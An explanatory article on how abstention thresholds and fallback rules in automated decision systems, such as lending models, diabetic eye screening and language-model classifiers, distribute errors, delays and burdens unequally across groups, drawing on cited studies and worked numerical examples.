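# How fallback and deferral rules for low-data cases shape who bears AI errors

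## What a fallback is and how to count who bears its errors

A fallback is whatever handles the cases that an automated decision system does not decide itself. Lenders, hospitals, benefit offices and online platforms use statistical models to judge people's applications and requests, and many of these models do not decide every case. When a model's answer is uncertain, or it has few records about the person, the case goes to a human reviewer or a second model, receives an outcome fixed in advance, or returns to the person with a demand for more proof. The choice of fallback determines who gains and who loses from missing information. For example, when England cancelled its 2020 A-levels, the main school-leaving exams, classes too small for the replacement grading formula kept their teachers' more generous estimates.

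Low-data cases, meaning cases for which a system has few records, few similar examples or poor-quality input, are common. *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate* (Kambara and Luce, 2025) estimates that 2.7 percent of US adults, about 7 million people, had no credit record in December 2020. Another 9.8 percent had a record too old or too sparse for the commercial scoring model used in the paper. A lender that relied on such a model would have no score for about one adult in eight.

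### The route of a case

A lender might use a model to predict whether a loan applicant will repay or default. The model also gives a number for its confidence in the prediction. The lender sets a threshold, which is a minimum level of confidence or amount of data. If a case meets the threshold, the model's prediction becomes the decision. Otherwise the model abstains, meaning it gives no decision, and the case goes to the fallback. The fallback is called deferral if the lender sends the file to another decision-maker, usually a person. It is called a default rule if a preset outcome applies and nobody examines the file individually, as when a lender refuses anyone without a credit score. The applicant may then be able to appeal the outcome.

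A case can drop below the threshold for different reasons. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) separates cases where the evidence is ambiguous from cases that resemble little or nothing in the training data. Both kinds may go to the same fallback. The fallback need not involve people. Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, lists manual review alongside a plain popularity ranking, which a recommendation system might show a user it has no data on.

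Some American mortgage applications are split this way between an algorithm and a human. The US housing department, HUD, runs a scoring algorithm for loans that its Federal Housing Administration insures. According to HUD's *TOTAL Scorecard* page, "Accept" means the agency will normally insure the loan without a manual review, and "Refer" means a human underwriter must decide. A referral is not a refusal, and it reflects a judgment about credit risk more than about thin data. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024) describes loans that fail an automated check but are approved because the underwriter accepts the applicant's explanation for a past credit problem. Other loans pass the check but are later denied because nobody could verify the applicant's income.

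In selective prediction, a model answers only when its confidence passes a threshold. Coverage is the share of cases the model decides itself, and selective accuracy is its accuracy on those cases. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) compute both numbers within each group as well as overall. Most of what follows depends on the group numbers.

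Companies publish figures that resemble coverage. Upstart, an American online lending marketplace, reported that 91 percent of its loans in the first half of 2026 needed no human involvement on its side. But that figure counts only the loans it made, so it leaves out people it refused or who gave up partway through applying, and it is not broken down by group.

### Counting errors group by group

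A lender can make two kinds of error. A false refusal turns away someone who would have repaid. A false approval lends to someone who defaults. Counting both, the total error rate for any one group is:

total error rate = coverage × model's error rate on the cases it keeps + (1 − coverage) × fallback's error rate on the rest

Every quantity on the right has to come from that group alone. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, train models to minimize nearly the same sum: the model's loss on the cases it keeps, the outside decision-maker's loss on the cases it passes along, and a fixed penalty for each pass. They point out that the older approach to abstention used only the fixed penalty for passed cases, which amounts to assuming that the fallback does equally well on every case, and much of the trouble in this subject starts with that assumption.

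In an invented example, a lender has 10,000 applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B. When its model has to decide every case, it makes 400 errors on A's applicants and 120 on B's. B's error rate is 12 percent, three times A's rate of 4 percent.

The lender then lets the model abstain and hires loan officers to review the cases it doesn't decide. The model decides 90 percent of A's cases and errs on 2 percent of those. It decides 60 percent of B's cases and errs on 5 percent of those. The officers err on 10 percent of the A cases they review and 20 percent of the B cases.

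Group A: 0.90 × 2% + 0.10 × 10% = 2.8%, or 280 errors

Group B: 0.60 × 5% + 0.40 × 20% = 11%, or 110 errors

Group A has 120 fewer errors and group B has 10 fewer, but B's error rate is now 3.9 times A's. Whether the gap has widened depends on the measure, because in percentage points it barely changed, from 8 to 8.2.

Group B gained less than group A because the officers improved less on the model's answers in B's cases. If the model's answers on the cases it keeps are unchanged, 180 of its original 400 errors in group A were in those cases. The other 220 were among the 1,000 cases it now hands over, a rate of 22 percent. The same calculation for B gives 90 errors in 400 cases, or 22.5 percent. The model was therefore about equally bad at both groups' hard cases, but the officers cut the error rate to 10 percent for A and only to 20 percent for B.

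Group B's handicaps also occur in real data. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) merged American credit records with mortgage and demographic data and found that a widely used credit score predicted default 7 to 9 percent less well for minority or low-income mortgage applicants, on a standard measure of how well a score separates defaulters from the rest. They traced this mainly to the data, such as files with few loans or few years of history, and training a separate model for each group barely helped. Small samples also lower a model's confidence, as *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) notes, so minorities' cases tend to fall below a confidence threshold more often. This is why the example gives B 60 percent coverage and A 90 percent.

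The widening ratio is also realistic, at least for the model's own errors. In one language task, Jones and colleagues let a model skip the half of the cases it was least sure of. Its error rate on the rest fell from 35 to 25 percent for the group it served worst, and from 23 to 5 percent for the next-worst group.

### Changing only the fallback

Suppose the lender keeps the same model and threshold but replaces the loan officers with an automatic rule. Assume also that 70 percent of the undecided applicants in each group would repay a loan. If the lender refuses all of them, it makes 700 false refusals in A and 280 in B. If it approves all of them, it makes 300 false approvals in A and 120 in B. Under either rule, the model also makes 180 errors in A and 30 in B on the cases it decides.

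| What happens to the uncertain cases | Group A errors | Group B errors | B's rate ÷ A's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model decides them anyway | 400 (4%) | 120 (12%) | 3.0 |
| Loan officers review them | 280 (2.8%) | 110 (11%) | 3.9 |
| Automatic refusal | 880 (8.8%) | 310 (31%) | 3.5 |
| Automatic approval | 480 (4.8%) | 150 (15%) | 3.1 |

The model is the same in the last three rows, so its coverage stays at 87 percent and its selective accuracy at 97.8 percent. If a lender published only those two figures, readers couldn't tell whether its policy wrongs 11 percent of group B or 31 percent.

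Both default rules also do worse than no fallback. The model's guesses on these cases were wrong about 22 percent of the time, whereas automatic refusal is wrong 70 percent of the time and automatic approval 30 percent. Abstaining reduces errors only when the fallback is wrong less often than the guess it replaces. The ratio in the last column is a poor guide by itself, because review has the worst ratio in the table but the fewest errors for both groups.

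The totals don't show who bears the errors, which depends on the fallback even when the model is the same. Under automatic refusal, at least 280 of B's 310 errors are refusals of people who would have repaid. Under automatic approval, at least 120 of B's 150 errors are loans that default, and the loss falls first on the lender.

Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, count a wrongly approved loan as a delayed harm to the applicant who later defaults, as well as a loss to the bank. The loss can also fall on third parties. In the first half of 2026, institutional investors bought 61 percent of the loan principal on Upstart's marketplace, its partner banks and credit unions kept or bought 31 percent, and Upstart held 8 percent. So when Upstart's model wrongly approves a borrower, Upstart often does not own the loan.

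Sparse data can also help a group. Under automatic approval, 12 percent of B's applicants receive a loan that a fully informed lender would have refused, against 3 percent of A's. A loan that someone cannot repay may not help them, but an error in their favour on a school grade or benefit payment clearly would. Whether a default rule helps or harms people, it most affects the group with the lowest coverage, because more of that group's cases fall under the rule.

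### Waiting and proving

This arithmetic leaves out time. A loan officer's correct decision counts as error-free even if the applicant waited a week for it. In the example, 10 percent of group A's applicants and 40 percent of group B's wait for review, a deferral gap of 30 percentage points. If a review takes five days, the average wait is half a day per applicant in group A and two days in group B. Sargeant and colleagues describe this as a two-track process. Applicants on the slower track wait longer and are also subject to the variability of individual loan officers. Two people of similar creditworthiness may be put on different tracks because the model has less training data about one of them.

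Applicants also have to prove their case. Bhutta and colleagues studied nearly 9 million American mortgage applications from 2018 and 2019. After they accounted for observable risk factors, Black applicants were still 2 percentage points more likely to be denied than comparable White applicants, and Hispanic and Asian applicants about 1 point more likely. Lenders often attributed these extra denials to "verification" and "incomplete application". The economists attribute at least part of the gap to risk factors missing from their data, and conclude that discrimination plays a smaller role than earlier research suggested. They also acknowledge that lenders may have given some minority applicants less help in completing the paperwork. Under either explanation, an applicant can lose a loan over documents, regardless of how likely they are to repay it.

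Delay and effort belong in separate columns next to the error rate. Combining all three into one number would require deciding how much a day's wait or tracking down a missing payslip counts relative to an error, and applicants and lenders would be unlikely to agree on that.

Appeals replace some errors with delays. If half of the people wrongly refused under automatic refusal appeal and win, B's errors fall from 310 to 170 and A's from 880 to 530, both still more than the model would have made by guessing. The 140 people in group B who get their loans this way have to wait longer and argue for them. Appeals also leave wrongly approved loans uncorrected, since nobody appeals against a loan they should not have received.

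### Errors that leave no record

The example assumes that someone knows which refused applicants would have repaid, but a lender usually doesn't. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) discusses this as a problem of "selective labels", in which the decision determines which outcomes anyone sees. A bank never observes repayment on a loan it did not make. Most of the outcomes can be missing. *Hidden Tails* (2026) assembled 390,644 applications from 2012 for the online lender LendingClub. Of these, 53,367 became loans, and 8,644 of those loans defaulted. The other 337,277 applications were rejected, so they have no repayment outcome.

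This makes refusal look better in the lender's records than it is. Each of the 120 false approvals that automatic approval causes in group B is eventually recorded as a default. The lender has no record of the 280 false refusals under automatic refusal, so if it tunes its fallback on recorded errors, refusal will seem nearly faultless. Comparing groups does not solve the problem if the comparison covers only accepted applicants. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) observes that such a measure misses any disparity among rejected applicants.

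Blattner and Nelson partly solved this problem by checking whether rejected mortgage applicants went on to default on other debts, such as car loans. They had first confirmed that defaults on these debts closely tracked mortgage defaults among people who did get mortgages. Separately, they built a statistical model of lenders' decisions to estimate the effect of making credit scores as precise for minority applicants as for everyone else. In this estimate, approvals of minority applicants would rise, and nearly half of the increase would come from fewer refusals of people to whom it already made economic sense to lend.

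## How a system decides that a case is too uncertain or too thin

The lender in the example set a threshold on its model's confidence. Other systems check, for example, how much several models disagree, how many records a person has, or whether a photograph is sharp enough to read. Each test sends a different set of people to the fallback, and a person who fails one can easily pass another.

### What sets off an abstention

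A classifier usually gives a probability for each possible answer, and the simplest trigger is a low top probability. Entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability, does a similar job. For two outcomes with probabilities p and 1 − p, it is:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Entropy is 0 when the model is certain, 0.47 when it gives one outcome 90 percent, and 1 when it gives both outcomes 50 percent. The system that Sargeant and colleagues analyse abstains when entropy reaches a set limit, so it abstains whenever the predicted probability lies in a band around 50 percent. A system can also use the margin, which is the gap between the two highest scores. Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) note in *The Margin Knows the Background* that all of these measures rank cases in the same order when there are only two possible answers. With more answers, the rankings can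 differ. If a model gives one diagnosis 50 percent and ten others 5 percent each, the margin is 45 points. If a single other diagnosis gets the remaining 50 percent, the margin is zero, though the top probability hasn't changed.

Low confidence catches people with middling or mixed records, as well as members of rare categories.

With a disagreement trigger, the operator runs several models on the same case, or runs one model many times while switching off random parts of it, and the system abstains if the answers vary too much. Gupta (2026), in *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification*, tested agreement as a confidence signal on IT support tickets that had to go to one of eight queues. Four small language models each classified every ticket under two different prompts. Agreement ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one 59 to 77 percent of the time, compared with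 50 percent for guessing. Disagreement tends to catch cases where the models had to extrapolate, but it misses cases where all of them learned from data with the same gap.

A model's confidence depends only on how the possible answers score relative to one another, so it can be high for a case unlike anything in the training data. Sahoo and colleagues separate two quantities in image classifiers. The difference between a picture's two best match scores shows how clearly one label beats the other. The average of the two scores shows how strongly the picture matches any label. A photograph of an unfamiliar animal might match every label weakly and still score much higher on one than on the others. A trigger based on distance from the training data would flag that photograph. It would also flag a patient with a rare condition or an applicant with a foreign employer, even if a person would find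 the case easy.

Some triggers don't depend on the model's output. A minimum sample size applies to anyone with too few records, such as newcomers, whatever those records contain. *Knowing When to Defer* (Mitton, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2025) studied models that predict pupils' answers to maths questions. One of its comparison methods needs 30 answers from a pupil to estimate ability, so it can't be used for pupils with fewer. A minimum can also apply to a whole group, as it did with England's small A-level classes. Audits use minimums too, and Sahoo and colleagues give no error rate for a group in which the model answered fewer than 25 images. This is statistically sound, but a group could be missing from the error figures because the model almost never answered its cases, so coverage needs to be reported alongside them.

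A missing record can rule out a person who has plenty of other data. IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic eye disease, requires two photographs of each eye. *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data* notes that this is a problem for patients with only one eye. In that study, IDx-DR could not analyse 7.8 percent of patients because images were missing, compared with 5.7 percent for a rival system that accepts a single photograph and a single eye.

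Finally, a written exclusion rules out a whole category of cases in advance. The eye-screening AI in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* had no clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration for patients aged 21 and under. A clinic following the clearance would have to send these patients elsewhere, even if their photographs were clear. Yet in this trial, the AI exams closed more gaps in young patients' care than the usual referral did.

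Excluding patients who are hard to photograph also lowers the reported share of ungradable images, meaning those too poor to diagnose from. In *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera* (2026), a study in Liberia, 26.7 percent of the initial photographs were ungradable. The share fell to about 17 percent after the researchers excluded 232 of the 1,589 participants because their eye conditions prevented adequate photographs.

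### Chow's rule for setting the threshold

The standard answer to where the threshold should go comes from a 1970 paper by Chow, to which *Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints* (2026) traces the cost-based approach. Let a correct decision cost 0, an error cost 1 and an abstention cost d. If the model has a chance e of being wrong about a case, then:

expected cost of deciding = e × 1 + (1 − e) × 0 = e

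cost of abstaining = d

Abstaining gives a lower expected loss than predicting whenever the probability of error, e, is greater than the penalty for abstaining, d. The total loss is the sum over cases, so choosing the option with the lower loss in each case gives the lowest total. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (Soen, 2025) proves the general version this way. With two possible outcomes, a model that picks the more likely one is wrong at most half the time, so it should never abstain if d is 0.5 or more.

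Gupta illustrates the rule with penalties of 0 for routing a ticket correctly, 1 for sending it to a human and 5 for sending it to the wrong queue. Dividing 1 by 5 gives d = 0.2, so the system should route a ticket only if it is at least 80 percent likely to be right.

This threshold is correct only if the confidence scores are accurate. When Gupta tried several thresholds on a conventional text classifier, 0.60 gave a lower average cost than 0.80, which suggests that the classifier understated its own accuracy. GPT-4o-mini, an older language model, overstated its accuracy. When its prompt included worked examples, it reported 100 percent confidence on every ticket but was right on only 45.9 percent of them. Under Chow's rule it would never abstain, and the average cost would be about 2.7 per ticket, compared with 1 for giving every ticket to a human. Gupta then recalibrated the scores using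 tickets with known answers. Every ticket now scored 48 percent, so they all went to a human. Recalibration had corrected the overall level of confidence, but it couldn't separate right answers from wrong ones because every ticket had started with the same score.

Confidence must also be accurate within each group. Suppose d is 0.2 for everyone, and consider the loan applicants for whom the model states 85 percent confidence. In group A, 86 percent of these predictions are right. In group B, which has a tenth as many such applicants, 75 percent are right. Overall, the model is right 85 percent of the time, so it would pass a calibration test. But group B's applicants have a 25 percent chance of an error, and the rule would have sent them to a reviewer if their stated confidence had been accurate. Sargeant and colleagues observe that developers rarely check calibration across the whole population,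 let alone within groups. The theory gives little assurance here because, as Jones and colleagues note, early work derived optimal abstention rules for well-specified models, meaning models whose form can match the real pattern in the data.

The other weak point is d, because Chow's rule uses the same value for everyone. The loan officers in the earlier example erred on 10 percent of the A cases they reviewed and 20 percent of the B cases. If their errors are the only cost of abstaining, and those rates hold for every case, d is 0.10 for A and 0.20 for B. When the model has a 15 percent chance of getting a case wrong, an applicant from A is better off with an officer and an applicant from B is better off with the model. A single d of 0.12 sends both to the officers and raises the B applicant's chance of an error from 15 to 20 percent. The right value of d varies further if a week's delay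 harms some applicants more than others.

### Noisy outcomes and scarce data

Suppose the lender's model gives two applicants a 70 percent chance of repaying. It bases the first estimate on 1,000 similar past borrowers, 700 of whom repaid, and the second on ten, seven of whom repaid. Both applicants have the same confidence score and entropy. But the true repayment rate for borrowers like the first is probably between 67 and 73 percent, while the rate for borrowers like the second could plausibly be anywhere from 40 to 89 percent.

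The first applicant's uncertainty comes from noisy outcomes and is called aleatoric uncertainty. Some borrowers lose their jobs and others don't, and more records of the same kind won't show whether this applicant will. The second applicant's case also has epistemic uncertainty, which comes from scarce data and shrinks as data arrive. Data on another thousand similar borrowers might show that 85 percent repay. A single confidence score mixes the two kinds because it gives only the best estimate of the probability, without showing how much evidence supports it.

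The right fallback depends on the kind of uncertainty. Sargeant and colleagues point out that an unaided human decision-maker can't see the future any better than the model can. Sending the first applicant to an officer who sees the same file so adds delay and perhaps little else. The second applicant's case, however, may be routine for an officer who has dealt with similar borrowers.

Running a model repeatedly makes it possible to estimate the two kinds of uncertainty separately. Subtracting the average entropy of the individual predictions from the entropy of the average prediction leaves the part due to disagreement between runs, which is the sign of scarce data. If every run gives 50 percent, both entropies are 1 bit and the difference is zero. If half the runs give 10 percent and half give 90, the average prediction is still 50 percent, with an entropy of 1 bit, but each run has an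 entropy of only 0.47, so the remaining 0.53 is due to disagreement.

Mitton and colleagues used this method with 100 runs per prediction, and warn that the split is not always clean. In two of their three models, the runs agreed more as a pupil's history grew, as the theory would suggest. In the third, disagreement grew over the first 20 questions before levelling off. Whether the pupil's earlier questions had covered the topic of the next one explained almost none of the disagreement in a linear analysis. A trigger based on disagreement therefore can't replace counting how much data the system has on a person.

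### When one threshold gives equal coverage

Sahoo and colleagues prove that groups have equal coverage at every threshold if and only if the score is statistically independent of group, meaning that a person's group gives no information about their score. This is because the same share of every group passes at every threshold exactly when the groups have identical score distributions, which is what independence means. Even if scores depend on group, a lender could still get equal coverage at one particular threshold. Equal coverage doesn't determine how often the model is wrong about each group.

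The condition is hard to meet with a useful score. If one group's cases are harder, a score that tracks errors well will usually be lower for that group. A random score would meet the condition perfectly but would be useless for finding errors. Sahoo and colleagues use random noise as a baseline. They mix it into a score, which narrows the coverage gap but increases errors, and check whether other ways of narrowing the gap do any better.

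Researchers tested three vision-language models, which classify a picture by comparing it with written descriptions, on images of land birds and water birds, some shown against a background that didn't match their habitat. The models answered only when their margin score, a measure of confidence, passed a threshold. With the threshold set so that they answered about 80 percent of all pictures, their answer rate for the least-answered group was 13 to 22 percentage points below the overall rate. One model answered 82 percent of all pictures but only 60 percent of those in its least-answered group. The models' confidence depended partly on the background, since changing it behind the same bird shifted the margin score.

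Using the top match score alone cut the gaps to between 4 and 6 points, but it raised the error rate on answered pictures by 1.5 to 2.3 points. On a second dataset, with 60 kinds of object in six settings, the same switch raised the error rate in the worst setting by 5.4 to 6.6 points, and for one model it did no better than adding noise. No score worked best everywhere. The groups here are backgrounds, and Sahoo and colleagues caution against treating the results as evidence about people.

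Mitton and colleagues tested abstention on data from 1,493 pupils on Eedi, an online maths platform. Their three models abstained on the 20 percent of predictions with the most disagreement, and accuracy on the rest rose by 2.3 to 3.0 points. Abstention rates were similar for girls, boys and pupils who gave no gender, at 19 to 22 percent, but were higher in Years 9 to 11 (22 to 29 percent) than in Years 5 to 8 (15 to 18 percent).

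Mitton and colleagues think the most likely reason is that older pupils face harder maths, and they do not consider the difference unfair. That seems reasonable if a teacher promptly reviews the deferred cases, but less so if the older pupils just wait longer. They also report that the weakest quarter of pupils had the lowest abstention rate, 16 to 17 percent, and are reassured that the models don't simply defer weak pupils to teachers. I expect a teacher would be less reassured, because the models can predict with high confidence that a pupil will fail a hard question, and this rule doesn't refer such predictions to anyone.

 

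The study also says little about thin records, because every pupil in it had at least 100 recorded answers.

### Whose eye photographs get rejected

An image-quality check looks for problems such as blur and dark areas before the system attempts a diagnosis. Screening for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness, provides unusually good evidence about which patients' images fail these checks.

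In an early case, Google installed a system in 11 clinics in Thailand to assess photographs of diabetic patients' eyes. Thailand had about 4.5 million diabetic patients and 200 retinal specialists. Nurses had been sending the photographs to a specialist elsewhere, which could take ten weeks, while the system could in principle give a result in under ten minutes. Its developers had trained it on high-quality scans and designed it to reject any image below a set standard. It rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, a 2020 article in MIT Technology Review. The nurses were scanning dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed them at work for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* and found that clinics with few resources had trouble producing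 photographs that met the model's quality thresholds.

Patients with rejected images had to visit a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for those who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Nurses sometimes believed that a rejected scan showed a healthy eye, and lost time trying to retake it. The researchers responded by changing the fallback so that eye specialists reviewed ungradable images alongside the patient's medical records before anyone made a referral (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). This spared some patients the journey, the missed work and the worry about a possible false positive.

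Later studies show who these patients tend to be. A Google system has now screened more than 600,000 people in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, and Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, checked photographs from 4,537 of them. The system rejected 20.9 percent and a panel of ophthalmologists 13.1 percent, so the system rejected at least 351 photographs that the specialists could grade. It rejected 32.5 percent of photographs from patients over 60 and 14.9 percent from younger patients. Patients whose photographs it rejected were referred. The developers had chosen a strict setting to protect the accuracy of the subsequent diagnosis. The system's 97 percent detection rate for severe retinopathy covers only gradable photographs, so it is a form of selective accuracy.

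Older patients were also less likely to receive a diagnosis in Germany. Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, used the system on 875 hospital patients without drops to widen their pupils. Staff could not get images from 10.5 percent of them, and IDx-DR rejected the images of another 26.1 percent. Patients who received a diagnosis had a mean age of 46, compared with 61 for those with rejected images and 64 for those without images. Small pupils, cataracts and the disease itself were common obstacles. Staff could not get images from 37 percent of the 63 patients with severe retinopathy in the left eye.

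Rejection rates also depend on how the clinic takes the images. One medical student's rejection rate in the German study fell from 47 percent on the first day to zero on the fourth. In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (2018), which allowed pupil-widening drops, the same product obtained adequate images from 96.1 percent of participants.

With a different kind of image, younger patients' scans can be the ones more often judged ungradable. *Retinograd-AI* (2025) assessed scans of people with inherited retinal diseases and rated 39 percent gradable for patients under 15, against about 80 percent for those over 30. The gradable share was 67.7 percent for Asian and mixed patients and 80.2 percent for White patients. It also ranged from 27 to 93 percent depending on the gene responsible, so differences in diagnosis may explain part of the ethnic gap.

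When a check rejects too few images, patients go home with unreliable results. The software in *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care* (2026) rejected no images, while human quality controllers judged 18.6 percent ungradable. It missed 5 of the 19 patients with retinopathy, including 2 whose images the controllers had rejected. In *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025), a study in India, the software accepted 99.5 percent of eyes. Human graders found 50 of the 686 eyes ungradable, and 21 of those 50 had cataracts.

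## Errors among the cases the model keeps

A threshold protects people only from errors that the model makes with low confidence. If a model is often confidently wrong about a group, abstaining can raise that group's error rate among the kept cases, even while the average error rate across all groups falls.

Take 100 people from one group. The model is right about 60 of them and wrong about 40, but most of its wrong answers are confident:

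| | Confident | Unsure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Wrong | 30 | 10 | 40 |

The model's accuracy across all 100 people is 60 percent. If it answers only when confident, it keeps 50 cases and gets 20 of them right, which is 40 percent. The other 50 go to a reviewer, although the model would have been right about 40 of them. A reviewer who errs on a fifth of these cases makes 10 errors, as many as the model would have made. The group still has 40 errors in total, and half its members have had to wait for review.

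### How a threshold cuts the margins

Jones and colleagues, who first reported this effect, explain it with a quantity they call the margin. It equals the model's confidence if the answer is right, and minus the confidence if the answer is wrong. (This is not the margin between a model's two highest scores.) For a question with two possible answers, they measure confidence as:

c = ½ ln (p / (1 − p))

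Here p is the probability the model gives to its chosen answer. Confidence is 0 when p is 50 percent and about 1.1 when p is 90 percent, so at 90 percent a right answer has a margin of about +1.1 and a wrong one about −1.1.

Now line up everyone in the group by margin, with confident errors at the far left and confident right answers at the far right. A threshold τ cuts out the middle of the line, from −τ to τ. The errors to the left of −τ stay, and so do the right answers to the right of τ:

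selective accuracy = share above τ ÷ (share below −τ + share above τ)

Raising the threshold removes both right and wrong answers. Accuracy on the remaining cases rises only if the threshold removes a larger fraction of the wrong answers than of the right ones. In the example, it removed 10 of the 40 wrong answers (25 percent) and 40 of the 60 right answers (67 percent), so accuracy fell from 60 to 40 percent.

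### Five datasets with a shortcut

Jones and colleagues tested this on five datasets in which a model can learn a shortcut that works for most people and fails for a few. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task is to tell whether someone is blond. Blond hair is associated with women in these photographs, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training examples show blond men. In a set of chest X-rays, the task is to detect fluid around the lung. Doctors often treat this with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It then tends to miss patients who have fluid but no tube, some of whom may not have a diagnosis yet.

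The researchers trained ordinary models without telling them anyone's group, and then raised the threshold step by step. Average accuracy rose on every dataset. Accuracy for the worst-served group did not:

| Dataset | Task | Shortcut | Worst-served group's accuracy as the model abstains more |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Is the person blond? | Gender | Falls |
| Waterbirds | Water bird or land bird? | Background | Mixed |
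| CheXpert-device | Fluid around the lung? | Tube or other device | Mixed |
| CivilComments | Is the comment toxic? | Mention of Christianity | Mixed |
| MultiNLI | Does one sentence follow from another? | Words such as "never" | Rises slowly |

On CelebA, the more confident the model was about someone in the worst-served group, the more likely it was to be wrong. MultiNLI, the language task, had the most favourable result, but answering only half of the cases still widened the accuracy gap between the two worst-served groups from 12 points to 20. Measuring confidence by how closely repeated runs of a model agreed produced similar trends.

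A group that starts with more errors might be expected to end with more, so Jones and colleagues also built a neutral comparison. It keeps as many right and wrong answers as the real model does at each threshold, but picks them at random without regard to group. In the earlier example, the lender's model kept 9,390 of its 10,480 right answers (90 percent) and 210 of its 520 wrong ones (40 percent). Applying those percentages to group B's 880 right and 120 wrong answers would leave about 788 right and 48 wrong, an error rate of 5.8 percent. The lender's model erred on 5 percent of the B cases it kept, so it did better than the neutral comparison. However, it decided only 600 of B's cases instead of 837, a drawback that the comparison does not measure.

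On all five datasets, the real models were substantially less accurate for the worst-served group than the neutral comparison. They fell much further short of a best case in which abstention removes that group's errors first.

### When accuracy must rise and when it must fall

Jones and colleagues prove a theorem about groups whose margins are symmetric around their average, as in a bell curve. The distribution must also be "left-log-concave", meaning that a running total of people, counted from the far left towards the middle, grows by a smaller percentage at each step. Bell curves, flat distributions and even mixes of two equally wide bell curves all qualify.

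Under these conditions, whether a higher threshold raises or lowers accuracy depends only on how accurate the model is when it answers everyone in the group. A higher threshold never lowers accuracy if at least half of those answers are right, and never raises it if fewer than half are. This is because the tails of such a distribution thin out proportionally faster towards their ends. When most answers are right, the wrong ones are further out in a tail, so a higher threshold removes a larger fraction of them than of the right ones. The reverse happens when most answers are wrong.

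Suppose a large group's margins follow a bell curve with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1. The model is right about 69 percent of its members. A small group, one tenth of the population, has the same curve with an average of −0.5, and the model is right about 31 percent of its members. With a threshold of 1, the model keeps 38 percent of each group. Accuracy rises to 82 percent for the large group and falls to 18 percent for the small one, while overall accuracy rises from 65 to 76 percent. An audit of coverage would miss this disparity because the model keeps the same share of each group.

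The 50 percent rule does not hold for lopsided distributions. In the table of 100 people, the model was right 60 percent of the time, but accuracy still fell because the group had an excess of confident errors. In the bird and X-ray datasets, the models were also right about more than half of the cases in the worst-served groups, but the margins were skewed towards confident errors. As the models abstained more, accuracy for these groups rose at first and then fell.

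A group can also fall further behind another while its own accuracy improves. Jones and colleagues prove that if two groups have bell curves of the same width and one is further left, the worse-served group does no better than under the neutral comparison at any threshold. The X-ray data came close to this pattern.

A recent replication by Sahoo and colleagues on the bird photographs fits the 50 percent rule. They first gave a vision-language model only two descriptions to choose from, "waterbird" and "landbird", and it was wrong about most of its worst-served group. When they lowered the target coverage from 90 to 70 percent, overall error fell from 28 to 25 percent, but the highest error rate in any group rose from 57 to 61 percent. The same model was more accurate when it chose among the names of 200 bird species, and its highest group error rate then fell from 31 to 24 percent over the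 same range. The worst-served group still did worse than under the neutral comparison in five of six tests on these photographs. There was no clear shortfall on their dataset of everyday objects.

### More errors or more deferrals

In some systems, the kept answers are about equally reliable for everyone, but the model keeps fewer answers for some groups. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial models on 1,000 voice-assistant requests, each in 51 languages, and kept an answer only if the model gave it a probability of at least 90 percent. Kept answers were wrong 4 to 5 percent of the time in English and at most 8.2 percent in any language.

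Speakers of languages other than English had more of their requests deferred. One model kept 59 percent of the English requests, 36 percent of the Swahili ones and 27 percent of the Javanese ones. It would have sent 32 percent of all Swahili requests to a person even though its answer was right, compared with 22 percent of English requests. A classifier trained on data from every language had a much smaller gap between languages in how often it kept correct answers, but up to 13.9 percent of the answers it kept were wrong. With that classifier, speakers of these other languages would have waited less often but received more wrong answers.

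A model can have a low error rate on one task and a high one on another. When Yao and colleagues gave one of the commercial models a sentence-comparison task like MultiNLI, using the same threshold, 29 percent of the Urdu answers it kept were wrong.

Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, measured how many questions models could answer in 16 African languages without exceeding their English error rates. Across seven models of up to 32 billion parameters, the share was 7.6 percent of a set of multiple-choice exam questions. The models were about half as accurate in these languages as in English, and their confidence scores ranked a right answer above a wrong one 60 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent in English. If the scores had ranked every right answer above every wrong one, the models could have answered 51 percent of the questions within the same error limit.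 Recalibrating the scores made no difference because it left their order unchanged.

The cause may be question difficulty rather than language. When Grimbly kept only the hardest English questions, so that English accuracy matched accuracy in the African languages, confidence ranked the English answers almost as badly. Matching questions by their difficulty in English left 54 to 91 percent of the gap, but the African-language versions were still harder for the models. The distinction matters little to someone relying on the system, because either way abstention helps least where the model is already weakest.

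### Predicting amounts

The same problem arises when a model predicts an amount, such as next year's medical bills. The system abstains when the estimated variance is high, since its prediction is then more likely to be far off. Shah, Bu and colleagues (2021), in *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria*, tried this on insurance records for 662 women and 338 men. As the model abstained on more cases, its error fell for the women and rose for the men.

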